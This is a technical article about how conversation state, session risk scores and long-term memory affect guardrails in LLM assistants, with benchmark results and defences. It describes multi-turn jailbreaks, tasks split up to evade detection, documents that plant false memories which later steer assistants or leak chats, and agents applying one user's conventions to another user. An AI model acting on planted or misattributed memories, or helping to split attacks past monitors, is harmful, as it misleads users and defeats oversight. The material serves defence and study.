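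In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. The group split the work into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, and gave the model false explanations of their purpose. If such tasks run in separate sessions, a risk score that starts from zero each session can't reflect their combined risk.

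The effects of earlier turns can build up without an attacker. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, studied how assistants come to endorse unsupported beliefs over 12 turns. In 27 simulated conversations with nine synthetic personas, periodic grounding prompts lowered the endorsement score by 0.55 points, on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. A single safety framing did about as well. Language models scored the conversations and nine personas is a very small sample, so the pilot provides little evidence about how often this happens to real users.

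### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

Cisco's security researchers have published two larger tests. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 25.86 per cent against Google's Gemma 3 (Computer Weekly, *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*) to 92.78 per cent against Mistral Large-2 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and were two to ten times the single-turn rates.

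In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies. They ran 2,006 single-turn prompts on each model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15.

| Model | Successful single-turn attacks | Successful multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

These three models did worse over several turns, but Amazon's three Nova models did better. Nova Lite's rate fell by almost 35 percentage points, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, 7.89 per cent. So more turns don't always help the attacker, and a single-turn score is a poor predictor of the multi-turn score. Settings also matter, as Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was about 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on.

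Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, so their figures show the attacks a guardrail runtime has to handle but don't measure what gets past one. They also used different methods for the single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap.

### Three signals and two ways to combine them

To catch accumulation, a runtime has to compute something from the whole session. Mishra and colleagues' framework computes three signals after each turn.

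The first signal measures drift. An *embedding* turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let e₀ be the embedding of the user's stated purpose and eₜ that of a summary of the conversation at turn t. Then

S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

which is 0 if the conversation has stayed on its subject and can rise to 2.

S₂ measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place. Every detail has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. For entity k, let wₖ be the total weight revealed so far, Wₖ the largest possible total, and aₖ the share of its listed attributes that the assistant has revealed. Then

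S₂(t) = Σ wₖ f(aₖ) / Σ Wₖ

With f(a) = a², one of the suggested choices, half a profile counts for much less than half of a complete one.

S₃ is the negative slope of the model's refusal rate over a window of six turns by default, so it rises as refusals become rarer. The reference code recognises refusals by keywords. Mishra and colleagues found that its output agreed with Llama Guard 3's safety labels on only 11.5 per cent of 200 samples. They kept the keywords because other researchers can easily reproduce the results.

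The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum. With S₁ and S₃ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the default is

CRA(t) = 0.35 S₁(t) + 0.45 S₂(t) + 0.20 S₃(t)

A person can see at once which signal raised the score. But the sum can't give a little drift more weight when the assistant is also giving away restricted information.

The alternative, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that reads the session turn by turn. Besides the three signals, it takes in the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly revealed entities, a refusal score and the verdict of any existing filter. It carries a hidden state from each turn to the next:

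hₜ = GRU(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ holds the inputs for turn t, and GRU is a standard type of network for sequences. This is another case of the state update rule F, but people can't read h as they can read `refund_limit`. A variant called CRA-Net DA learns to remove information about the attack type from its internal representation, which should stop it from relying on the typical wording of each type.

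### CRA-Bench and its harmless twins

Testing session scores on the CoSafe dataset can give misleading results. All its gradual attacks have three user turns and all its other sessions have one, so a program that only counts turns separates them perfectly.

CRA-Bench avoids this. Its first version has 1,200 sessions of eight user turns each: 600 harmful sessions and 600 harmless *twins* on the same topics. Software generated the sessions from templates, in equal numbers for fragmentation, behavioural conditioning and aggregation leakage. A second version uses GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the templates to reveal detectors that had only memorised phrases.

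Mishra and colleagues trained on 60 per cent of the sessions, set thresholds on another 20 per cent and tested on the remaining 240 sessions. They set each threshold to catch 90 per cent of the harmful sessions in the second group. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a random harmful session scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. False alarms are the share of harmless twins that scored above the threshold.

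| Detector | AUROC, original | False alarms, original | AUROC, paraphrased | False alarms, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 66.7% | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 29.2% | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole transcript | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The weighted sum is barely better than guessing. CRA-Net looks excellent until the wording changes, so it had learned much of the wording. CRA-Net DA keeps its ranking but flags about one harmless twin in six on the paraphrased version. (The twins are deliberately hard cases, so ordinary customers might set it off less often.)

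In aggregation leakage, the otherwise sensible signal S₂ rates the harmless twins as riskier than the harmful sessions. The twins ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, so the answers are full of names and places. The harmful sessions concern invented people, whose names the software recognises less often. When CRA-Net trained without this type of attack, its AUROC on it was 0.000, meaning it scored every harmless session as riskier than every harmful one.

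Training on more types of attack helps somewhat. When Mishra and colleagues added two types to the training data, the average AUROC on a type missing from training rose from 0.384 to 0.628. They acknowledge that CRA-Net is not a general detector for unseen types of attack.

The last row of the table may be the most useful. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive general model, separated the sessions perfectly by reading the transcript. On the expanded benchmark, the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard came close, at 0.996 and 0.992, without training on it. Mishra and colleagues rule out GPT-4o-mini for routine use because of its cost, its delay of one to three seconds and the need to send conversations to another company. But at their estimate of $0.0003 per session, having the model read a million sessions once each would cost about $300.

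CRA-Net's speed advantage is also smaller than the network's run time suggests. The network takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but computing the signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 processed the whole transcript in 84 milliseconds. In a 128-turn conversation, computing the signals takes about 1.7 seconds per turn because the code recomputes them over the growing history.

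The framework is motivated by sessions that an ordinary content filter misses when it checks one turn at a time. None of the listed baselines runs such a filter, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of these sessions it would have missed.

### From synthetic sessions to human ones

To test whether training on templates helps against people, Mishra and colleagues used 750 gradual attacks from CoSafe and 222 harmless chats from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. All had three user turns. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic sessions, reached an AUROC of 0.919, and CRA-Net DA reached 0.929.

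CRA-Net's ranking carried over from synthetic to human attacks much better than its threshold did. With the threshold set on synthetic data, it caught only 20.7 per cent of the human attacks (about 155 of 750) and flagged 1.8 per cent of the harmless chats. An operator has to set the threshold before the attacks arrive, so these rates are closer than the AUROC to what it would see in practice. A threshold set afterwards to catch 90 per cent of the human attacks would flag about 16 per cent of the harmless chats.

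Even the AUROC may be too high. The attacks and the harmless chats come from different collections, so a detector could separate them partly by style, a problem the twins in CRA-Bench were meant to prevent. Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 on the same conversations, while Qwen3Guard reached 0.997.

Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on ordinary traffic instead, and call the result ready for deployment. With a threshold of 0.492, CRA-Net DA raised no false alarms on 1,000 ShareGPT conversations and caught every harmful session in the expanded benchmark. But lowering the threshold to 0.476 made it flag all 1,000 conversations. If scores shifted by 0.016, perhaps because customers changed how they write, a system with no false alarms could start flagging every ordinary conversation.

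There is also a mistake somewhere in these figures. The lower threshold supposedly caught 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and the higher one 100 per cent, but raising a threshold can't catch more of the same sessions. The recommendation to calibrate on ordinary traffic is sound, but a shop would have to repeat the measurement on its own conversations.

### A score that remembers

A simpler score shows what any session-level detector does to conversation state. Suppose the shop computes `risk_score` as

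R(t) = 0.8 R(t−1) + r(t)

where r(t) is the guard's score for turn t alone. R starts at zero, and the shop hands the session to a person when R reaches 0.7. Each turn keeps 80 per cent of the old suspicion and adds the new. In one conversation every turn scores 0.2, and in another every turn scores 0.15. The guard, reading single turns, would let all of them through.

| Turn | R with 0.2 per turn | R with 0.15 per turn |
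|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.504 |
| 6 | 0.738 | 0.553 |
| 12 | 0.931 | 0.698 |
| 13 | 0.945 | 0.709 |

The 0.2 conversation triggers the alarm at turn 6, which is what the shop wants if the customer is assembling something forbidden. But the 0.15 conversation also triggers it, at turn 13, even if the customer is harmless and just writing bluntly and at length about a broken lamp.

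With a constant score r, R approaches 5r, so the alarm eventually goes off if every turn scores above 0.14 and never does if none do. Raising the alarm threshold to 0.8 would avoid flagging the blunt customer, whose R can't exceed 0.75, but it would delay the other alarm from turn 6 to turn 8.

R(t) is the sum of all the turn scores so far, each multiplied by 0.8 for every turn that has passed since. If the guard overrates a message, about half of the error remains after three turns, whereas the error from a wrong `refund_limit` does not shrink over time.

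While the error lasts, however, it can change verdicts on other messages. For example, a customer whose first ten turns score 0.1 each has an R of 0.446, which could never exceed 0.5 at that rate. The guard then wrongly scores an angry but harmless message at 0.4. R rises to 0.757, and the shop transfers her to a person. If she had sent the same message first, R would have been 0.4 and the shop would not have transferred her.

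Earlier turns can lower the score in the same way. In the 0.2 conversation, R is 0.672 after turn 5, one turn short of the alarm. If the next three turns score zero, R falls to 0.344, and it then takes four more suspicious turns to reach 0.7. This helps an honest customer, since one bad moment shouldn't count against her for an hour, but it also helps a patient attacker. A guard that underrates a message has a similar effect, and tests by She and colleagues showed that ordinary retrieved documents can cause this error.

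Mishra and colleagues suggest that a system should require a sustained period of low risk before clearing a session and treat repeated near misses as a warning. In the example, R could fall after turn 5 while the shop kept a record of the near miss. This would make waiting less useful to an attacker, but it would also keep blunt customers under suspicion for longer.

Earlier turns can push the shared `risk_score` too high or too low, so the shop should trust it no more than it trusts the customer whose messages shape it. The shop can reasonably use a high score to require another login or involve a person. It should not use a low score as a reason to skip the login check or raise the refund limit, because a customer can earn a low score just by being polite.

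### How much history to keep

A runtime can't store every conversation forever, so it needs a rule for which earlier turns still count. *Multi-turn context* describes a message buffer in Cisco's DefenseClaw guardrail software. By default the buffer holds 10 turns per session and 200 sessions, and a session expires after 30 minutes. Cisco describes the buffer as supporting code, not a dedicated multi-turn detector. The documented guardrail checks work on the content they receive, and users have no setting for the buffer's length.

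If the shop's score R uses only the last w turns, the conversation at 0.2 per turn can't score above 1 − 0.8ʷ. With a five-turn window, that limit is 0.672, too low to trigger the alarm. With a ten-turn window, the alarm still triggers at turn 6, and the blunt customer's harmless conversation peaks at 0.669 without triggering it. Any window from 6 to 12 turns gives the right answer for both conversations in this example. That range depends entirely on their scores, and an attacker who kept to 0.15 per turn would also avoid the alarm.

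How much conversation a window covers also depends on what it counts. DefenseClaw's buffer records one message at a time, so if an application stores both sides of the conversation, ten entries may cover only about five exchanges. A score that used the buffer would then have the five-turn window.

DefenseClaw's buffer holds 200 sessions and removes the oldest when it is full, so how long one user's history lasts depends on how many sessions other users open. If a busy shop opened 20 new sessions a minute, the buffer would fill in ten minutes, and a customer's earlier turns could disappear long before the 30-minute limit, while on a quiet server they would still be there.

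Time limits have a similar weakness, since a customer who returns after 31 minutes may start with a clean record. Longer limits use more memory and keep more private text. As a compromise, Mishra and colleagues propose keeping the riskiest entities in their record of disclosures along with the recent ones. They warn that a short window would miss a name mentioned at turn 5 and again at turn 45.

A shop could also discard old messages but keep their scores. It could even discard the scores and keep only the latest value of R, which already summarizes everything before it. But without the messages, nobody can check R. If the shop later finds that its guard misread the courier's remarks, it can recompute the scores only for sessions whose messages it still has.

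### A blocked message that keeps blocking

Keeping too much history causes the opposite failure, because a guardrail that rereads all of it on every turn will find the same forbidden message each time. HKU SPACE's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a republished post by AWS staff, calls this one of the most common pitfalls in conversational AI. In its example, a guardrail forbids talk of bananas and refuses a user who asks whether the company sells them. It then refuses the user's request to book a flight, and would refuse any later request, while the banana question remains in the chat log.

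The documented default for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service in question, would produce this lockout, although the documentation does not describe the lockout itself. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that the guardrail assesses everything in the messages unless the developer marks parts of them with the `guardContent` field. An application that marks nothing and resends its history with each request therefore submits the old message for checking every time.

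Once a developer marks any text, the guardrail skips the rest, so marking only the newest message ends the lockout. However, AWS contradicts this later on the same page, where it says that a word filter still reads text outside the marked blocks. If that is correct, a forbidden word in the history could keep blocking a customer even after the fix, so this is worth testing.

For Bedrock's other interfaces, AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains why an application might check only the current input. Earlier messages may already have passed the guardrail, and checking them again takes time and money. This reasoning holds only if the history hasn't changed since the guardrail checked it, and a client that stores the history can alter it. It also assumes that messages that passed separately are safe together, an assumption that multi-turn attacks exploit. The AWS post acknowledges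 that some attacks span several turns, and suggests starting with only the latest turn and adding more if the application needs them.

AWS thus recommends, as a starting point, the behaviour that Drupal's users reported as a bug. Both can be right, because a topic ban concerns only the current question, making an old question about bananas irrelevant, while detecting a request split across several turns requires the earlier turns.

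Strands Agents' *Guardrails* documents another remedy, in which the agent-building toolkit overwrites the user's message in the history when a Bedrock guardrail blocks it, so that follow-up questions can pass. The toolkit can also overwrite the model's replies, but that option is off by default. Overwriting also keeps the blocked text out of the model's later input, which removes one source of bad influence on later replies.

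Overwriting is still a write to conversation state, and it can change the wrong message. If a memory feature has added remembered facts after the user's message, code that replaces the last entry would delete the facts and leave the forbidden text in place. Overwriting also destroys evidence. A detector run on the transcript at turn 8 has no record that the guard blocked three of the previous seven messages, though those blocks may be the best sign of trouble in the session.

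The shop could avoid the choice by storing the verdict separately from the text. After a block, it would remove the message from what the model and the topic filter read, but still add the turn's score to `risk_score`. A customer who asked one question about a forbidden topic would then get one refusal and a small, temporary rise in `risk_score`, while six such questions in a row would still send the conversation to a person.

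## State that outlives or crosses conversations

The shop's `risk_score` disappears when a session ends, along with any mistake in it. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a long-term memory, so that customers don't have to repeat their preferences. In March a customer asks the assistant to summarise a lamp repair guide she found online. Text in the guide leads the assistant to save a note that she prefers to buy spare parts from a particular dealer. In June, in a new session, she asks where to find a bulb, and the assistant recommends that dealer.

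Neither the March turn nor the June turn would look wrong if checked alone. In March the assistant saves a shopping preference, which is what the memory is for, and in June it gives a plausible answer to a polite question. But the preference came from a web page, and the assistant later treated it as the customer's own. To catch this in June, the shop would need to know where the preference came from, and by then the page is no longer in the conversation. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, conclude that a detector that examines single turns can't observe both the saving of such a memory and its later use.

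### Writing, storage, retrieval and influence

The note has to pass through four stages before it does any harm, and the shop can observe something different at each.

| Stage | In the example | What the shop can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The assistant saves the note in March | The proposed note, the text the assistant had just read, and whether the customer asked to save anything |
| Storage | The note stays for three months, and the system may merge it into a summary | The note's age and edits, and its sources if the system recorded them |
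| Retrieval | The system selects the note for the June question | Which notes it selected, and for which user and request |
| Influence | The model recommends the dealer | Whether the answer changes when the model runs without the note |

Contaminated text can become harder to recognise when a system summarises it and reuses the summary, because the suspicious wording may be gone while the effect on later answers remains. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls this *memory laundering*. Summaries can also add certainty. In one experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, an agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had, and editing those notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

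The chance that a planted note affects a later answer is the product of three rates:

P(influence) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

A high figure for any one of them is weak evidence about the product, and a low attack rate within a single session doesn't show that an agent is safe across sessions. The experiments in *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) covered session context, memory and *skills*, which are stored procedures that an agent can reuse. Leading agents remained vulnerable to planted content across interactions even when attacks confined to one interaction rarely worked. Skills were the most vulnerable of the three.

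### How often planted memories take effect

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured the three rates separately on six models. The attacker could alter a document that the user would give to the assistant, but could not read or edit the assistant's memory and took no part in later conversations.

For the writing stage, the researchers paired documents from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user. Of the 700 pairs, 500 aimed to change how the assistant talks or what it believes about the user, and 200 aimed to change what an agent does with its tools. A write counted only if a language model judged that the saved note matched the intended meaning.

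The later stages used new sessions without the original document, with 400 planted memories mixed among harmless ones. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The table gives the write rates for assistants that save their own memories, and the later-stage rates for related requests.

| Model | Write rate, behaviour | Write rate, actions | Retrieval rate, actions | Use rate once retrieved, actions |
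|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The study's most quoted number, 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, is a write rate, which measures how often the assistant saved the false memory. Once the memory had been retrieved, GPT-5.5 used it in 54 per cent of related conversations.

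With unrelated requests, the retrieval rate fell to between 3 and 18 per cent. This protection depends on the assistant retrieving memories selectively, but some assistants, including ChatGPT according to Pulipaka and colleagues, put every stored memory into the model's input.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved the memories aimed at influencing actions, but when they were already in the store, it used them in 60 per cent of related tasks. Its protection therefore came mostly from not saving them. The model would offer much less protection if a bad memory entered the store another way, perhaps through an import or another agent.

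Across all three stages, the researchers report success in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of related conversations for behaviour and 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for actions, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1 per cent for behaviour and 5 per cent for actions. Multiplying the rates along each row of the table doesn't reproduce these ranges. For GPT-5.4's actions, the product is 79 per cent, higher than any model's combined figure. The memory system may explain the difference, because GPT-5.4's write rate for actions was only 61.5 per cent when a separate program decided what to save.

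The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes the figure of 60 to 89 per cent for harmful actions as a share of successful injections, but the paper itself describes it as a share of successful retrievals. The paper's description matches its definition of the measure.

The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on public websites. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, which confirms that the laboratory results carry over to real products. Because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked, the 96 per cent rate doesn't measure how often Claude saves planted memories in general.

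The software around a model strongly affected the write rate. GPT-5.5's rate dropped when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products. Instructions also helped, but unevenly. An automatically optimised warning against saving memories from documents cut GPT-5.5's behaviour rate from 99.8 to 1.2 per cent, and an attack adapted to the warning raised it only to 15.2 per cent. On Kimi K2.6, the same warning held the rate to 6.2 per cent, but an adapted attack raised it to 64.6 per cent.

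Existing filters for prompt injection leave gaps here as well. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) covers four such filters, and none combined a high detection rate with few false alarms when used off the shelf. All four missed a larger share of the attacks that gave only weak signals. A planted preference for a dealer would probably be one of these attacks, since it looks much like a real preference.

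### What ordinary conversations leave behind

Planted text is only one source of bad memories. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 350 settings to study overgeneralised preferences. The settings combine seven patterns of interaction, five kinds of everyday assistance, two languages and five versions of each conversation. One version is the routine 24-turn conversation and the other four are its injected counterparts, so only 70 settings are purely routine. The agent ran each setting three times, starting from the same clean state each time.

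To compute the harm score, the researchers rated the new text in each changed file from 0 to 3 for weaker permission (p), wider tool use (t) and skipped safety checks (s). With a weight w for the file, the score is

harm(file) = w × (p + t + s) / 3

and the total is the sum over all changed files. The weight is 3 for core memory, instructions and tool defaults, 2 for the agent's identity and the user's profile, and 1 for temporary notes. If a customer's "don't bother confirming today" becomes a lasting note in core memory, rated 3 for permission, 0 for tools and 2 for skipped checks, it adds 5 points. GPT-5.4's average of 5.47 for routine conversations is therefore a little more than one such note, although several smaller edits could produce the same score.

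Every injected conversation contains the whole routine conversation, so the small gap between their scores on most models means that the injected item added little to what the other 24 turns had already done. On some models, certain injected versions even scored lower than the routine one. The benchmark didn't test an attack on its own, so the small gap doesn't show that a routine conversation does as much damage as an attack.

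The results also varied by language in ways that are hard to explain. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.23 in English and 3.82 in Chinese, while Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.20 scored higher in Chinese. To check the score, seven people rated 40 file changes. The score flagged 87 per cent of the changes that most raters considered risky, but it also flagged many that they considered minor. Scores were lower in 50 conversations based on real users' chats than in the synthetic ones, but still above zero for every model.

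Xu and colleagues also built a defence called StateGuard. After a conversation, it compares the agent's files with their earlier versions, uses one or more language models to check whether each addition is dangerous, and reverses any that are flagged. The most thorough mode uses a vote among three models, which are given instructions about the three kinds of risk.

| | No defence | StateGuard, three voting models |
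|---|---|---|
| Average harm score, lowest to highest model | 4.35 to 6.42 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Risky changes missed | All | 4 to 5% |
| Harmless changes reversed | None | 49 to 61% |
| Cost per conversation | None | $0.0036 |

A harm score near zero is not enough to show that StateGuard works well, because a program that reversed every change would also score zero. StateGuard is more selective than that, but it still reverses about half of the harmless changes. If an agent made 100 changes, ten of them risky, a false alarm rate of 60 per cent would mean reversing 54 harmless changes along with nine or ten risky ones. That is a heavy loss for a memory meant to save customers from repeating themselves.

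By contrast, a much simpler filter that looks for unnatural text reversed few harmless changes but missed at least 90 per cent of the risky ones, presumably because an overgeneralised preference reads naturally.

Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of reversing them. This would keep more useful memories, but a user who gets tired of frequent questions may tell the agent to stop asking. The benchmark measures weakened confirmation, among other things. The shop could ask only about notes that affect payments or permissions, and save others, such as a preferred delivery day, automatically.

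### Using metadata to find coordinated writes

StateGuard examines the content of each change, while *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) mainly examines how entries arrived. An attacker who controls several accounts or a data feed may plant many entries that support each other, and these tend to share writers, arrive in bursts or come from similar contexts. When the agent retrieves a batch of entries, MemShield checks it for these patterns without a language model. It lets clean batches through and sends borderline ones to a model for judgement.

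The tests covered 12 attacks and 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset. Median recall, the share of attacks caught, rose from 0.30 to 1.00, and MemShield made 67.8 per cent fewer calls to the judging model. When entries were judged one by one, recall was 0.31 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and zero with Mistral 7B. For the batches that the model judges, the method also gives a statistical limit of about 8.2 per cent on false alarms. The limit holds on average, and only if later clean batches resemble those used for calibration.

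MemShield should work best against attacks that need many entries. The note about the lamp dealer is a single entry written during an ordinary session, so there is no burst or shared writer to detect. Innocent events can also look coordinated. After a faulty batch of lamps, dozens of customers might report the same defect within an hour. Unless the shop's calibration data includes such days, the detector might hide complaints that staff need to read.

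### Documented cases in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot

Researchers have reported memory flaws in widely used assistants since 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how untrusted content could plant a memory in ChatGPT's macOS app that caused later chats to leak to an outsider. OpenAI had closed an earlier report about false memories as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In September 2024, after a demonstration of the leak, it blocked the exfiltration route in version 1.2024.247. According to the post, websites and documents could still write memories after the fix. The fix also doesn't remove memories already stored, and the post advises users to review theirs.

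Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* shows that a document could lead Gemini to save false information about a user. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have noticed the false entry. Google received a report of the problem in December 2024 and rated both its likelihood and its impact as low, and the post mentions no fix.

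Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later case in ChatGPT, in which memories again persisted into new chats and leaked data from them. Radware, a security company, reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware also showed that false memory entries about a user's medical history could lead to harmful advice, even without a data leak.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on assistants' memory, and Microsoft (2026) found companies trying something similar for marketing. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. All came from real businesses rather than criminal groups, and ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

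Microsoft counted attempts, not memories that assistants saved. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviours in Copilot. Microsoft's protections include filtering for known attack patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and giving users a page where they can view and delete saved memories.

Deleting an entry may not remove everything that came from it. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records every source available to the model when it writes a memory. If a user deletes a source, all memories derived from it become unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1 per cent of the turns erased 73.0 per cent of derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8 per cent when it had processed four turns at a time. With whole-session summaries,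 the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. A team that expects to delete bad entries should therefore have the model process only a few turns at a time.

### One user's habits in another user's answers

The memories discussed so far each belong to one person. Many organisations instead run one agent with a shared memory for a whole team. An entry in that memory can cause contamination between users, where something from one person changes another's result, leakage, where one person's private information reaches another, or both.

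Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *No Attacker Needed* that contamination can happen without an attacker. In their main example, one user explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and when a colleague later asks how many patients there were last year, it uses the first user's definition without saying so. The shop could have the same problem. If one customer says he is happy to take store credit for his refunds, and the assistant stores that as a general rule, the next customer may get credit when she wanted her money back.

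Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and tested them with GPT-4o on two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace. They compared each later task with and without the earlier conversation in shared memory, and counted how often the convention changed the result. They also tested a filter that rewrites each conversation to remove personal conventions before storing it.

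| Setting | What the users share | Changed results | Changed results with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | Conversation text | 57% | 6% |
| eICU hospital data | Past questions with solution code | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III hospital data | Past questions with solution code | 60% | 41% |

The filter worked well on conversations because the convention existed only in the text. In the hospital settings, it cleaned the text but not the stored code, so a rule such as rounding costs to whole numbers survived, and the agent copied it into new solutions. On eICU, nearly all the failures were wrong answers rather than visible errors, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

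These rates don't show how often colleagues interfere with each other in practice, because the researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks on related subjects. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. The contrast between text and code is more useful than the rates because it depends less on the model.

Labelling each memory with its owner may not stop an agent from applying it to another user, because the model may fail to follow labels in its prompt. In experiments described in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received preferences labelled with each user's name, and instructions that the current user's preferences took priority. They still sometimes followed someone else's, such as another traveller's preference for business class.

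A database can enforce the same rule before the model receives anything. For a user u and a query q, it should hold that

retrieved(q, u) ⊆ {entries that u may read}

Lin and colleagues describe experiments with invented users in which an agent searched a shared pool and retrieved other users' entries. Giving each user a separate store, filtering by owner during the search, and checking who owned the results each prevented this. Ding and colleagues add the rule that a shared write may keep or narrow the audience for a piece of information but must never silently widen it. For the shop, this would mean that nothing a customer says can move from a `user:` value to an `app:` value unless staff decide to move it.

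These rules don't help when people legitimately share an entry and one of them misapplies it. The hospital team was allowed to read the stored definition of "last year", but the agent would also need information showing that the definition applied only to one person's question.

### Caches, session identifiers and simultaneous requests

Users can also affect each other through parts of the software that people don't usually think of as memory, such as a *cache*, which stores results so that the system doesn't have to compute them again. According to NVIDIA, NeMo Guardrails added caching for its guard models' answers in version 0.18.0 because identical inputs are common, and each model has its own cache.

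Such a cache is safe only if any two requests that match the same stored result would have received the same verdict. The message "Yes, send it there" is harmless when the customer has just confirmed her own address, but not when she is redirecting someone else's parcel. If a guard reads the whole conversation but the cache compares only the latest message, the cache could apply the first verdict to the second case. This is a general condition for caching verdicts, not a reported fault in NVIDIA's product. The shop should also clear the cache when it changes the guard's policy, because the stored verdicts were reached under the old policy.

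Even an exact text match may not be enough. Lin and colleagues cite work on systems that save a model's internal computations to avoid reprocessing the same text. Reusing these sometimes led to different decisions than recomputing them, because the saved computations carried information from the context in which they were first made.

NeMo Guardrails has had one documented leak between model calls. The change list that GitPedia reproduces for version 0.20.0, released on 22 January 2026, includes a fix for a "reasoning trace leak across llm calls". A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Since version 0.18.0, the library had passed these traces on as separate events, which let developers apply rails to them. The one-line entry gives no cause or consequences. NeMo Guardrails can make several model calls to answer one message, so the leak may have stayed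 within a single user's request. The entry is evidence that text can end up in the wrong call, but not that one customer's text reached another customer.

Two users can end up in the same session by accident. Suppose the shop uses the order number as the `thread_id` so that a customer can return to her conversation. She orders a gift, and the recipient later writes to the shop about the same order. The runtime finds the existing thread and continues it. The recipient now has a session in which `user_auth` is already true, and the assistant may discuss the buyer's address or card. Random identifiers would prevent this too, as would a fresh login check whenever someone resumes an old thread.

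Separate sessions can also affect each other through a shared resource. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines software that tests agents by running many attempts in parallel. In one system, attempts at the same task had different names but shared a workspace, so one could overwrite another's results. In another, each agent had its own browser session, but the sessions used shared accounts on the same web application and the same database. A third system loaded fresh data for every attempt and kept the attempts independent.

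For the refund assistant, this problem is most expensive when two requests arrive at the same time. Suppose the shop now keeps a running total of refunds for the 95-euro lamp, and the customer has already received 40 euros. She then sends two simultaneous requests for another 40, perhaps by pressing a button twice. The system reads the total of 40 for both requests before updating it. For each request, it calculates a new total of 80, checks that this is below 95, pays 40 euros, and stores 80 as the new total. The shop has still paid 120 euros, but its records show 80.

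Both requests followed the rules, and every stored value was correct when they read it. To prevent the overpayment, the database must check the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step, so that the second request reads 80 and fails.

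## Taint tracking and information flow control for conversation state

Many of the failures so far happened because a flow read a value that carried no record of where it came from. Programmers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. *Taint tracking* marks values from untrusted sources and carries the mark to everything computed from them. *Information flow control* adds rules about which marked values may influence which decisions. Together, they could stop a payment flow from using a `refund_limit` of 1,000 that came partly from a courier's remark.

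### Labels for secrecy and labels for trust

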